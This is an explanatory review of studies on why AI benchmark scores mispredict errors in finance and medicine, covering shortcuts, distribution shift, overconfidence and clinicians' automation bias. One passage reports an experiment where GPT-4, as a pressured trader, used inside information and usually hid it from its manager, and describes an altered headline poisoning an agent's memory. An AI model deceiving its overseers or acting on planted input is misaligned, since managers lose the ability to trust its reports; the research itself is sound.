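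In *BigFinanceBench*, Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) graded each step of models' work on 928 questions. The best model earned 58.8% of the points, and none got more than 45% of the final answers right. These scores are low partly because the authors kept only questions that at least two AI systems had already failed. The study comes from Rogo, which has its own financial research agent, and two of the authors have since moved to OpenAI, which makes one of the tested models.

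Neither test reports how well human analysts do. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, mostly from 2025, on 7,500 questions about American filings, and included human experts for comparison. With the relevant text supplied, the experts correctly answered 92% of questions about a single passage and 86% of those that followed one company over several years. The best models correctly answered 57% and 44%.

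Incomplete answers explain part of the gap. GPT-5 with web search answered 43% of the single-passage questions fully correctly, and only 15% of its answers contained an error or contradiction. Nearly all the rest were accurate but incomplete. Fin-R1, a finance-trained model, had the best single-passage score but fell to 10% on questions covering several years, while GPT-5 stayed at about 44%. A bank that chose a model by its single-passage score could therefore end up with one that does poorly on multi-year questions.

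### Retrieval, arithmetic, conventions or outdated assumptions?

When nobody gives a model the relevant text, many of its errors come from retrieval, the step of finding that text. In *Fin-RATE*, none of the four models tested with automatically retrieved passages answered more than 27% of any type of question correctly. But the models received only five passages per question, and an agent that can keep searching might do better.

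Arithmetic seems to matter much less for strong models. In *BigFinanceBench*, models that had found the right figures and definitions earned similar marks for the calculation, so most of the difference between models arose before that step. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) examined spreadsheets built by AI agents. For the Claude and GPT agents, 85% of the faulty attempts came from misreading or poor professional judgment, and 13% from mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For agents based on other models, the shares were 52% and 47%.

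Judgment often means knowing an accounting convention. One *BigFinanceBench* question asks whether the software company Dayforce overstates its adjusted profit if software development counts as a real cost. To answer, a model has to notice that the reported profit of $410.5 million leaves out $90.1 million of development spending, which would reduce it to $320.4 million. Kuang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Skills*, found that models with similar overall scores can have very different gaps in their accounting knowledge. The 30 models they tested had weaknesses in areas that older tests rarely covered, such as deferred tax and lease classification.

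Models also use outdated documents. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) put the same 18 questions seven times to the Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent that comes with the Vals AI test. In six of the seven runs, the agent opened an Amazon filing for the wrong fiscal period. In another case, it read a company's 2024 annual report although the 2025 report was in the same search results. The model may have assumed that the latest year it knew well was the current year, but the study didn't test this.

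Galeone and colleagues, who work for the vendor Alomana, attribute 13 of 20 failures to the agent's instructions, four to the model and three to the tools. They count the use of an outdated filing as a fault in the instructions, because telling the agent to check the period could fix it. Other language models that reviewed the same failures mostly attributed them to the model. The disagreement is mainly about how to define each category, and a firm can add the instruction to check the period under either definition.

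### The tone of news and the name of the company

Analysts also use models to judge whether news is good or bad for a company. A standard test set contains 4,840 sentences from financial news, according to *Advancing Financial Engineering with Foundation Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). These sentences have been public for years, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can judge the tone of recent news. The headline scores that still predicted returns after the model's training cutoff are better evidence.

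But the right reading of a sentence can depend on events outside it. "We have adequate liquidity" is routine in a normal quarter, but if the invented lender writes it in the week that short-term borrowing freezes, an analyst should ask how long the cash will last. A collection of old sentences can't show whether a model's reading would reflect the freeze.

What a model already knows about a company can also affect how it reads news about that company. In an early experiment, Glasserman and Lin had GPT-3.5 rate headlines with and without the company's name and traded on the ratings. For headlines from the model's training period, removing the names improved returns. Ren and colleagues explain that the model's general knowledge of the company distorted its reading, and that this outweighed any benefit from remembering later prices.

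This result is now mainly of historical interest, and it is unclear whether a famous name still distorts how current models read a headline. Later work suggests that hiding names is a weak remedy. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which models worked out hidden company names and dates from small clues. They also report that altered headlines can change an agent's trades.

### Can models work out how an event will spread?

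A freeze in short-term borrowing might first push down bank shares, then the shares of small companies that depend on bank loans, while investors move into government bonds. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Understand What They Predict?*, tested whether models can infer such chains of cause and effect. They gave six models short descriptions of 937 real events from 2018 to 2025, along with the values of 20 market indicators over the previous 63 trading days.

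For each event, a model drew a graph with arrows from the event to the indicators it would affect directly, and from those indicators to others. To show the direction of each effect, the model labeled arrows from the event "up" or "down" and arrows between indicators "same" or "opposite". It also gave a short explanation for each arrow and chose whether the effects would last 7 or 15 days.

Nobody knows the true graph for a real event, so Zheng and colleagues tested whether the graphs were useful. A separate model, Qwen3.8-27B, forecast the indicators over the chosen period, once from past prices alone and once with the graph added. It saw neither the event description nor the indicators' names, so it couldn't rely on its own knowledge of the event. The main measure was the average of

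|predicted value − actual value| / s

where s is a fixed standard deviation for each indicator, so that volatile indicators don't dominate. Another measure compared the centre and spread of the predicted daily returns with those of the real ones.

No model's graphs improved the forecasts on both measures. The graphs from Llama-3.3-70B reduced the average error by 3.7% but made the forecast distribution of returns 6.9% less accurate. GPT-5's graphs made the distribution 2.4% more accurate but increased the average error by 4.0%. The graphs helped little even though some models may have been trained on reports of how markets reacted, since the events weren't chosen to fall after the models' training cutoffs.

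The test is indirect, because a correct graph helps only if the forecasting model can use it. The forecasting model apparently could to some extent, since Llama-3.3-70B's graphs led to smaller errors than scrambled versions or graphs Llama had produced for other events. The graphs therefore contained some information about the particular event.

Several models also gave the same relations and explanations for different events, sometimes ignoring what was specific to each event. Some arrows showed a direction of effect that contradicted the attached explanation.

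## Why do test scores fail to predict where errors will fall?

A test score averages over the test cases, so it can hide large differences in performance between kinds of cases, especially when one kind is rare. Two models can also get the same score while making different mistakes.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose a hospital tests two models on a set of records in which 5% are rare cases, such as reactions to new drugs. The figures are invented:

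| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Common cases right | 97% | 95% |
| Rare cases right | 60% | 98% |
| Score when 5% of cases are rare | 95.15% | 95.15% |
| Score when 30% of cases are rare | 85.9% | 95.9% |

The test scores are equal because

0.95 × 97 + 0.05 × 60 = 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 98 = 95.15

The hospital then uses the models in a specialist clinic where 30% of cases are rare. Model A's accuracy falls by more than 9 points and model B's rises slightly, although neither model has changed. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, derives the exact formula for calm and crisis periods in markets, and it holds for any two kinds of case:

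change in error rate = (change in share of rare cases) × (error rate on rare cases − error rate on common cases)

For model A this is 0.25 × (0.40 − 0.03) = 0.0925, or 9.25 points. For model B it is 0.25 × (0.02 − 0.05) = −0.0075, or −0.75 points. The hospital can't work out either factor from the overall score.

It could score the rare cases separately, but may have too few of them. A test of 400 records would contain about 20, and a score of 60% on 20 cases has a margin of error of about 21 points either way. Twenty cases are enough to tell A from B, but a kind of case that makes up 1 record in 200 would appear only about twice.

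In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) use 49,832 intensive-care notes to predict whether patients will die within 30 days of discharge. About 1,830 of the notes concern patients who did. A model that predicted survival for everyone would be 96.3% accurate and miss every death. Mu and Chen therefore report a measure that depends on how many deaths the model finds and how many of the deaths it predicts are correct.

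Rewording questions can also change which ones a model gets wrong without changing its score. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared models' answers to a set of questions with their most common answers to reworded versions. Accuracy usually changed by 5% or less, but up to 23% of individual results differed even when accuracy didn't change at all.

### Underspecification

Models A and B could have come from the same training process. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. The models may have learned different rules, but the developer can't use their test scores to choose between them.

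One example is a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Most patients have routine blood tests in the morning, while patients the doctors are worried about have extra tests at other hours. The model can therefore predict kidney injury partly from the time of a test, which reflects the doctors' concern and the ward's schedule more than the state of the kidneys.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of this model on the records of American veterans, using three network designs and five random seeds (a seed sets the arbitrary numbers from which training starts). On the ordinary test, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. When the researchers shifted the times in the test records and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the kidneys, the scores fell and varied more. Two versions that differed only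 in their seed each changed many of their decisions, mostly at different points in different patients' records. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without any times did just as well on the ordinary test, so the times were not needed to score well on it.

The same study trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their accuracy varied by less than 1% on the standard test but by much more on tests with misspellings, negations or misleading word overlap. A version's rank on the standard test was a poor guide to its rank on most of these harder tests, so a developer who picked the top scorer would not usually have picked the most robust version.

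Some patients' predictions depend on the random seed used in training, as *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) points out. It cites a result that two models trained from different seeds should disagree about as often as each is wrong. If two models each err on 5% of yes-or-no cases and disagree on 5%, then each is wrong alone on 2.5% of cases and both are wrong on another 2.5%, because exactly one is wrong whenever they disagree. Retraining with a different seed would then leave the score the same but move half of the errors to other patients.

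Few developers could afford to retrain a leading language model 100 times, so the evidence about these models comes from comparing different ones. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Any two models with accuracy above 60% gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. The higher figures partly reflect unequal accuracy, but the paper also found substantial disagreement between models with the closest scores.

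### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but not elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink surgeons had drawn around suspicious moles. The ink predicted cancer well in the test images because a doctor had already judged those moles, but it is useless for a patient no doctor has examined. Ignoring the ink would probably have lowered the model's test score, whereas the kidney model could ignore the time of day without scoring lower.

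Language models use shortcuts in text too. In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked models whether the social history in a hospital note recorded drug use. When it recorded none, Llama-3.1-70B still reported drug use in 66% of notes about drinkers and 29% of other notes. This shortcut would raise the model's score on a ward where most drinkers also used drugs, but it would cause errors at a clinic where most drinkers didn't.

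Mentions of drinking explain only part of the 37-point gap between drinkers and other patients. Deleting them lowered the rate of false reports for drinkers from 66% to 55%. Notes about drinkers probably differ in other ways, for instance by mentioning smoking more often. Telling the model to reason step by step helped more, cutting the rate to 34% for drinkers and 7% for the others.

Step-by-step reasoning did harm in a later experiment. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, whether discharge summaries showed any of 16 diseases for which they considered gender irrelevant. Changing one gender word changed the answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, and most often for high blood pressure. The summary itself stayed the same, so the new word may sometimes have contradicted it and confused the model. Reasoning step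 by step corrected 36% of the model's wrong answers but made 48% of its right ones wrong. A hospital therefore can't assume that a remedy for one shortcut will work on another task.

Mu and Chen warn that a model can learn shortcuts from text unrelated to the patient, such as templates, separators and standard phrases, which differ between hospitals. They identified such features inside their model and suppressed them during fine-tuning, which improved its predictions. Their main test used notes from the same collection as the training data, so it doesn't show that the model would do better at another hospital.

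In finance, models can use dates and remembered prices as shortcuts. Many models in Jia's audit used the date this way, and remembered prices may have inflated the earlier results in *Profit Mirage*.

A test can contain enough shortcuts for a model to pass without doing the task. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small text-only model on the public questions from a large chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On the held-out questions, it beat every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It evidently relied on clues in the wording of the questions.

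### Changes to a hosted model

Many hospitals and banks use models that run on a vendor's servers. The vendor can change a model without notice, and the customer's test score then comes from a version it no longer uses. Some vendors offer dated versions that stay fixed, but they eventually retire them.

A new version of a model can match the old version's test score but make its errors on different cases. If a vendor replaced model A with model B, the score on the hospital's old test would still be 95.15%, but errors on common cases would rise from 3% to 5%. Clinicians who had learned to double-check the rare cases would now be checking the ones that model B handles best.

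### Scores go out of date

Even if the model stays the same, the material it works on gets newer. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) measured the effect by training small models from scratch, each on web text from a single year, and testing them on text from other years. The text came from three collections, the longest covering 2013 to 2025.

Let L(s, t) be the loss of a model trained on year s and tested on year t, where a higher loss means that the model predicts the text less well. Some years' text is harder for every model, so the researchers subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year itself:

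excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

If a model trained on 2015 has a loss of 3.10 on text from 2020, and a model trained on 2020 has a loss of 3.00 on the same text, the excess loss is 0.10. (These numbers are invented.)

Excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between the training text and the test text. For the same gap, it was greater when a model was tested on text newer than its training data than on older text. A likely reason is that people keep writing about the past, so text from 2020 covers many events of 2015 but not the reverse. Hospitals and banks always use models on text newer than the training data, which is the harder case.

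Thomas and colleagues then tested 19 open models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, on 12 datasets whose items have dates. The datasets include 4,067 biomedical questions from 2014 to 2025 and 8,281 questions about company reports from 1999 to 2019. Others cover patents, court decisions and software flaws.

They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna on two of the datasets, with reasoning turned off. Both models did worse on newer items in SCIDOCA, which asks which paper a passage cites, and better on newer items in StreamingQA, a set of questions about news from 2007 to 2020. These trends may not reflect what the models know. In SCIDOCA, for example, the model chooses among all the papers that an article cites, and newer articles tend to cite more papers, so the model has more options to choose from.

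In both directions, recent scores were the best guide to the next one. For the 19 open models, the average errors in predicting the next score were:

| Prediction based on | Next year's score | Next month's score |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Straight-line trend | 2.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Latest score only | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Chronos-2, a forecasting model | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

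Using only the latest score cut the yearly error by 35% compared with using the average of all past scores. The yearly figures pool all 12 datasets, and the monthly figures leave out the biomedical and financial questions, so the benefit in either field could be larger or smaller.

Old scores can also lead a firm to choose the wrong model. In a task that sorts scientific papers by subject, choosing by the average of past scores would have meant picking Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 years tested, although Qwen3-32B with reasoning was the best model in ten of them. Across the datasets, yearly forecasts that accounted for time roughly halved the share of choices that lost more than two points of accuracy.

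All these methods predict average accuracy. A hospital that correctly expects accuracy to fall from 93% to 91% still doesn't know which 9% of answers will be wrong.

### Changes in who uses the model

New users make different requests. Seegmiller and Preum compared models fine-tuned on one group's prompts with models fine-tuned on the test group's own prompts, across 192 combinations of training and test prompts. When the groups differed only in time, losses tended to increase with the number of months between them.

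Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts to see what had changed. Later prompts were longer and gave more detailed formatting instructions. Heavy users often reused templates, while occasional users asked about a wider range of subjects. The templates may partly explain why losses between user groups were so large even though their prompts were fairly similar. When a model was trained and tested on the same group, its training data may have included near-copies of the test prompts, even though the researchers had removed exact overlaps. Hospitals and banks also use many templates, so a new form could cause a similar loss in a model fine-tuned for their staff.

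### Do larger models make the problem disappear?

Larger and newer models have narrowed some gaps. GPT-6 Sol seems to lose less accuracy than most older models did on exam questions where none of the options is right. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, stronger models and those with reasoning turned on were more stable when someone reworded a maths problem, although their wrong answers still varied.

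General improvement also reduces the harm from a change in the mix of cases. If an upgrade raised model A's accuracy to 99% on common cases and 80% on rare ones, its accuracy in the specialist clinic would be 4.75 points below its test score instead of 9.25. It would make fewer errors on the original test, but rare cases, which staff seldom see, would account for 51% of them, up from 41%.

In the prompt study, doubling the size of the model didn't help. A model with 14 billion parameters lost 89% of its comparisons across user groups, and a version with 7 billion lost 88%. Both models are small, so this is weak evidence about the largest ones.

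Questions about images give a clearer example of a gap that remained in the leading models of late 2025. Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models questions from six image and video tests without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of the accuracy they had when the images were included. Guessing explains part of this, since random guesses get a quarter of four-option questions right. But the models also described images they hadn't been given, and the newest version of a model sometimes did so more often than older ones.

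Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, replaced chest X-rays with others that had the opposite right answer. A system that relied on the X-ray should have changed nearly all its correct answers, but four systems kept about half of them. Accuracy on the original X-rays couldn't have revealed this.

The effect of model size on other shortcuts is unknown. The experiments on alcohol and gender used models that are now old or small, and repeating them on current models would take few resources.

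### Unpredictable errors and untested ones

Testing could have revealed many of these errors before anyone used the model. The hospital could have scored rare cases separately, and the developers of the kidney model could have shifted the times in its records. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) recommends similar checks for models that simulate a patient's future record: reporting results for rare and common events separately, checking whether forecasts rely on administrative details such as discharge codes, and testing the model on a different population without retraining it.

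Nobody can run every possible check, because just twenty yes-or-no features of a record, such as whether it mentions alcohol, allow 2²⁰ (over a million) combinations. Finding a shortcut therefore depends on someone suspecting the right feature, so even an error that is predictable in principle can come as a surprise.

Other errors are unpredictable because the data contain no information about the right answer. Poudel proves this for two possible worlds that are identical in calm periods and differ only in a crisis. Data from calm periods can't distinguish the two worlds, so training a model on more of it won't help. In the hypothetical week when borrowing freezes, the lender might survive if the central bank lends freely and fail if it doesn't, and no number of ordinary quarterly reports would show which will happen.

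The timing of crises is also hard to predict. Poudel trained simple models on eight years of data at a time to predict the daily direction of ten share indices, then tested them on the next two years. A formula for the change in error rate correlated at 0.73 with the size of the actual change when it used the share of crisis days that later occurred, but at 0.08 when it used only earlier data. The 0.73 overstates how well the formula works, because both quantities include the change in the share of crisis days. The 0.08 shows only that one simple estimate failed, and a better one might do more.

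A bank can test how a model reads a report written during a freeze without knowing when a freeze will come. It can write such reports itself and have its analysts judge the model's answers, although they may disagree about what the right answers are. No hospital could have included the drug reaction in a test before doctors first recognised it, but any hospital could have done so once the journal had published the description.

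## Why do doctors and analysts miss the errors?

When testing misses an error, the clinician or analyst who reads the output is usually the last person who can catch it. The output often gives them no warning, because models tend to sound confident even when they are wrong.

### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

A model can be well calibrated on familiar questions and badly overconfident on others. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked for an answer and a confidence level. They then replaced the right option in each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and asked again. The first two rows below are GPT-5's results, and the third combines them:

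| Questions | Answered correctly | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| Right option replaced | 19.2% | 69.1% |
| Mix of 95% original and 5% altered | 79.6% | 80.3% |

On the altered questions, GPT-5's confidence was 50 percentage points higher than its accuracy. Across the whole mix of questions, the gap is less than one point, so a hospital that checked only overall calibration would miss this overconfidence.

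The altered questions probably exaggerate the problem. They still contain all the clinical facts, so a model that knew the missing answer might reasonably have rejected the option "insufficient information". But current models show a similar weakness. GPT-6 Sol, for instance, rated most of its wrong exam answers at least 90% likely to be correct.

A model can also be overconfident in only one kind of case. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was right every time under most conditions, with an average confidence of 75% to 85%. When signs of Alzheimer's disease and depression conflicted, it was right only 44% of the time but still 73% confident. That result comes from just nine trials.

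Questions whose answers became known only after a model's training cutoff are a cleaner test, because the answers can't be in the training data. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested five models on 300 such yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events. Every model was overconfident, with average confidence exceeding accuracy by between 4.5 percentage points (Claude Opus 4.5) and 16 points (Qwen3-235B). When the models were at least 90% confident, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time.

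Nel also concludes that extended reasoning worsens calibration, but this rests largely on a very poor score for GPT-5.2 that looks like a scoring artefact. Nel asked for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 gave at least 50% for 299 of the 300 questions, yet it answered "yes" to only 69. It had apparently reported its confidence in its own answer, so a confident "no" was scored as a confident "yes". The figures in the previous paragraph seem unaffected.

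Only 12 of the questions came from the finance and economics categories, so the study provides little evidence about analysts' work. Poor calibration could lose money in trading, since an agent's stated confidence often determines how much it buys. According to Ren and colleagues, nobody has yet tested whether it does.

### How often do clinicians follow wrong advice?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The group given error-free recommendations scored 84.9%, while the group whose recommendations contained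 planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

The adjusted difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The trial can't show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice, because both groups received advice. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), KAUST's announcement of a talk about this research, mistakenly describes the comparison group as unassisted.

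Other experiments show that a model can improve decisions overall while also causing errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then could revise each answer after seeing one with sources from CORA, an assistant that searches medical literature. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering alone.

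The benefit depends on how often the model is right when the physician is wrong, and the reverse. Let a be the share of decisions where only the model is right, and b the share where only the physician is right. The physicians adopted CORA's answer in 64.3% of the first kind of case and gave up their own in 35.4% of the second. The change in accuracy is therefore approximately

0.643 · a − 0.354 · b

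In this study, a was 23.2% and b was 6.5%, which gives a gain of 12.6 points, close to the actual 11.8. The gain disappears once b is about 1.8 times a, which is unlikely on ordinary questions with a good model. But on cases that are unfamiliar to the model and that specialists usually get right, accepting its advice just as readily would lower their accuracy.

CORA's citations seemed to make its wrong answers more persuasive. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no support in the citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a citation supported CORA kept their own answer in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer plausible. Still, the result is worrying for analysts too. In the Tesla example, both revenue figures come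 from genuine reports, so checking the sources would make the wrong growth rate look more reliable.

The way a model presents its advice also matters. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases:

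| GPT-4's output | Change in accuracy compared with no help | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. "Followed" means that the radiologist gave the same wrong diagnosis (for the list, its first entry), which some would have done without help. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after an adjustment for this, but not a significant one on the cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong.

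*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three more randomised trials. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In the second, physicians with access to GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took more time. In the third, from 2026, diagnoses were better with AI, whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

Evidence from real practice is mixed. In the Nairobi study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians who later reviewed the 1,469 responses found potentially harmful recommendations in 115. They judged that the clinician had fully or partly adopted 67 of these (58%). But clinicians changed nothing in response to the tool in 62% of visits, so they weren't accepting everything it recommended. In 118 visits, the tool also reduced a risk that was present in the clinician's first notes,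 so it may have prevented more harm than it introduced.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot's assessments. A program trained to distinguish notes written with and without the chatbot did little better than chance. Wholesale copying is therefore unlikely, but this comparison could easily miss a few doctors who each accepted one wrong suggestion.

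### Do experience and warnings help?

Experience seems to help in some settings, though not enough to solve the problem. The clearest example is a mammography experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, which gave 27 radiologists suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

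Experience had less effect in experiments with real language models. Spitzer and colleagues found a similar pattern among radiologists with more than 12 years in the field and those with less. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* found no significant difference in benefit between intermediate and senior physicians, but it had only 42 participants and could have missed one.

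Time pressure may make the errors worse. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which used a different kind of AI, wrong advice led experts to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments. This happened about equally often with and without time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth when the experts had to hurry.

Warnings have shown some promise. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks, plus a rating and a traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

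The trial can't separate the effect of the general figure from that of the traffic light. The light was based on ratings from three models of different families, so it probably helps most with errors those models wouldn't make. Planted errors are more likely to be of this kind than natural ones. If the rating models also rated as correct the claim that chromosome 22 is the smallest, the light might well be green.

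All these experiments involved clinicians, so applying the results to analysts requires some guesswork. An analyst often has more time and can open the filing, but may check dozens of figures in one sitting. The planted errors were also unusually frequent. A reader who has seen 200 correct answers in a row may check the next one less carefully than a participant who met an error in every second case.

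### Stated reasons and actual causes

A careful reader may check the model's reasoning as well as its conclusion. This can expose a bad argument, but even a sound argument may not be how the model reached its answer. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 played a trader under pressure and was given inside information. In most runs GPT-4 traded on the information, and it usually hid this from its manager.

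That situation was designed to induce bad behavior, but models' explanations can be unreliable in ordinary tasks too. In one study that Ren and colleagues cite, models classified financial data and named the inputs that had mattered, but these didn't match the ones that had driven their answers. Another study found that models largely copied any analyst rating in a report, even a fake one. A model could support a copied rating with accurate remarks about profit margins and debt, and an analyst who checked every remark would find no mistake.

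An agent's memory can make the real cause of an error even harder to find. In an invented example from the same survey, someone alters a headline to say analysts have upgraded Nvidia. The agent stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive, buys shares two days later and buys more two days after that. Its explanation for the second purchase may mention only the positive outlook. A manager could agree with that reasoning and never discover that the belief came from a false headline.

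One way to test an explanation is to remove the supposed cause and run the model again. If an agent's explanation for a sale is a headline, an analyst can remove the headline and check whether the agent still sells. A single rerun isn't enough, because models don't always make the same decision twice. In a study of financial agents, the leading models gave the same result on identical inputs between 50% and 96% of the time. If a model makes the same decision 80% of the time, a fifth of its decisions will change on a rerun even when the headline had no influence.

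Doctors may also pay too little attention to a model's explanation. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists in the step-by-step group followed it in 90.8% of cases with a correct explanation and 94.0% of cases with an incorrect one. This suggests that many radiologists were judging the diagnosis rather than the reasoning, so a faulty explanation wouldn't necessarily have alerted them to a faulty model.

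A doctor treating one patient mainly needs to know whether the model's argument is sound. A hospital deciding whether to keep using the model also needs to know what caused its answers, because a shortcut that never appears in its explanations can keep producing errors.

### When the right answer comes late or never

Later events don't always reveal that an output was wrong, even after someone has acted on it. The invented discharge summary wrongly attributes the patient's reaction to the antibiotic, so her family doctor may keep her on the heart drug. If she has another reaction four months later, she may go to a different hospital, where nobody has a reason to tell the first one about its mistake. If she stops taking the drug for some other reason, the error may never be noticed.

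Many errors also cause no visible harm. Follow-up reviews in the Nairobi study found no adverse outcomes from any of the 115 potentially harmful recommendations. Clinics that looked for errors only when patients got worse would have missed all of them, including the 37 that the physician panel considered major safety concerns.

A hospital can also miss errors if it scores a model by comparing its advice with the clinician's final notes, because any wrong advice the clinician accepted will count as correct. The model will therefore appear to perform better the more clinicians trust it. In the Nairobi data, this scoring method could have hidden some or all of the 67 harmful recommendations that clinicians adopted.

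Even when errors do come to light, the delay can hide a sudden change. Suppose a model makes 20 serious errors a month. Half of them eventually surface, spread evenly over the following year, so the hospital learns of about 10 a month, or 30 in three months. Then an update doubles the error rate. In the next three months, the model makes 60 additional errors, which have had an average of 1.5 months to surface. The number of extra errors the hospital learns about is

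60 × 0.5 × 1.5 / 12 ≈ 3.8

The total rises from 30 to about 34, a difference that could easily be chance, although the model is making twice as many errors.

In finance, prices soon show whether a trade made money, but not whether the model's reasoning was right. Ren and colleagues cite a live test in which eight of nine models failed to make money over 24 trading days, while the S&P 500 fell by 6.9%. A manager running one of those eight could plausibly blame the market. If a model misreads a filing but the shares rise for an unrelated reason, the trade can still make money, and then nobody is likely to recheck the filing.

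The invented lender shows how ambiguous the label can be. Suppose the model calls the lender sound, and the lender survives because the central bank steps in. Its survival doesn't show whether the model judged it correctly or missed a serious danger that the central bank removed.

### Why fewer reports don't mean fewer errors

Hospitals can also ask users to report errors when they see them. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe an assistant at a university hospital in Brussels that finds information in patients' records, summarises them and drafts notes. Users could rate each response and add a comment. The hospital first ran a pilot with volunteers and then opened the assistant to physicians, nurses and students:

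| | Pilot (one month) | Routine use (about five months) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 28 | 1,028 |
| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Positive ratings | 25 | 90 |
| Negative ratings | 22 | 100 |
| Share of responses rated | 5.8% | Under 1% |

The number of conversations per month rose about sixfold, while the number of ratings per month fell from 47 to about 36.

The rate of negative ratings depends on more than the number of errors. If users give negative ratings only to errors, it is

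negative ratings per response = e × n × r

where e is the share of responses with an error, n is the chance that the user notices it, and r is the chance that a user who notices it reports it. The rate was 22/815, or 2.7%, in the pilot. Assuming one response per user message, it was 100/20,225, or about 0.5%, in routine use.

This fall could mean that the assistant improved or that users reported a smaller share of the errors they noticed, and the ratings alone don't show which. Suppose that 10% of responses contain an error and users notice half of these errors. If the chance that they report an error they notice drops from 54% to 10%, the share of responses reported falls from 2.7% to 0.5%. It falls by just as much if the error rate doubles to 20% and the chance of reporting drops to 5%.

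Griot and colleagues think the volunteers in the pilot were unusually willing to give feedback, partly because they knew they were in a study. They also suggest that busy clinicians skip ratings because of the extra clicks, and have little reason to respond when an answer is merely good enough. These explanations are plausible, but the study didn't test them.

Unclear responsibility for errors may also discourage people from reporting them. In the AI Now Institute report *AI Comes for Nursing*, Wells and Park (2026) write that nurses often have to work with untested AI tools without guidance on who is responsible for the tools' errors. A nurse who might be blamed for accepting a wrong summary has a reason to correct it without reporting it.

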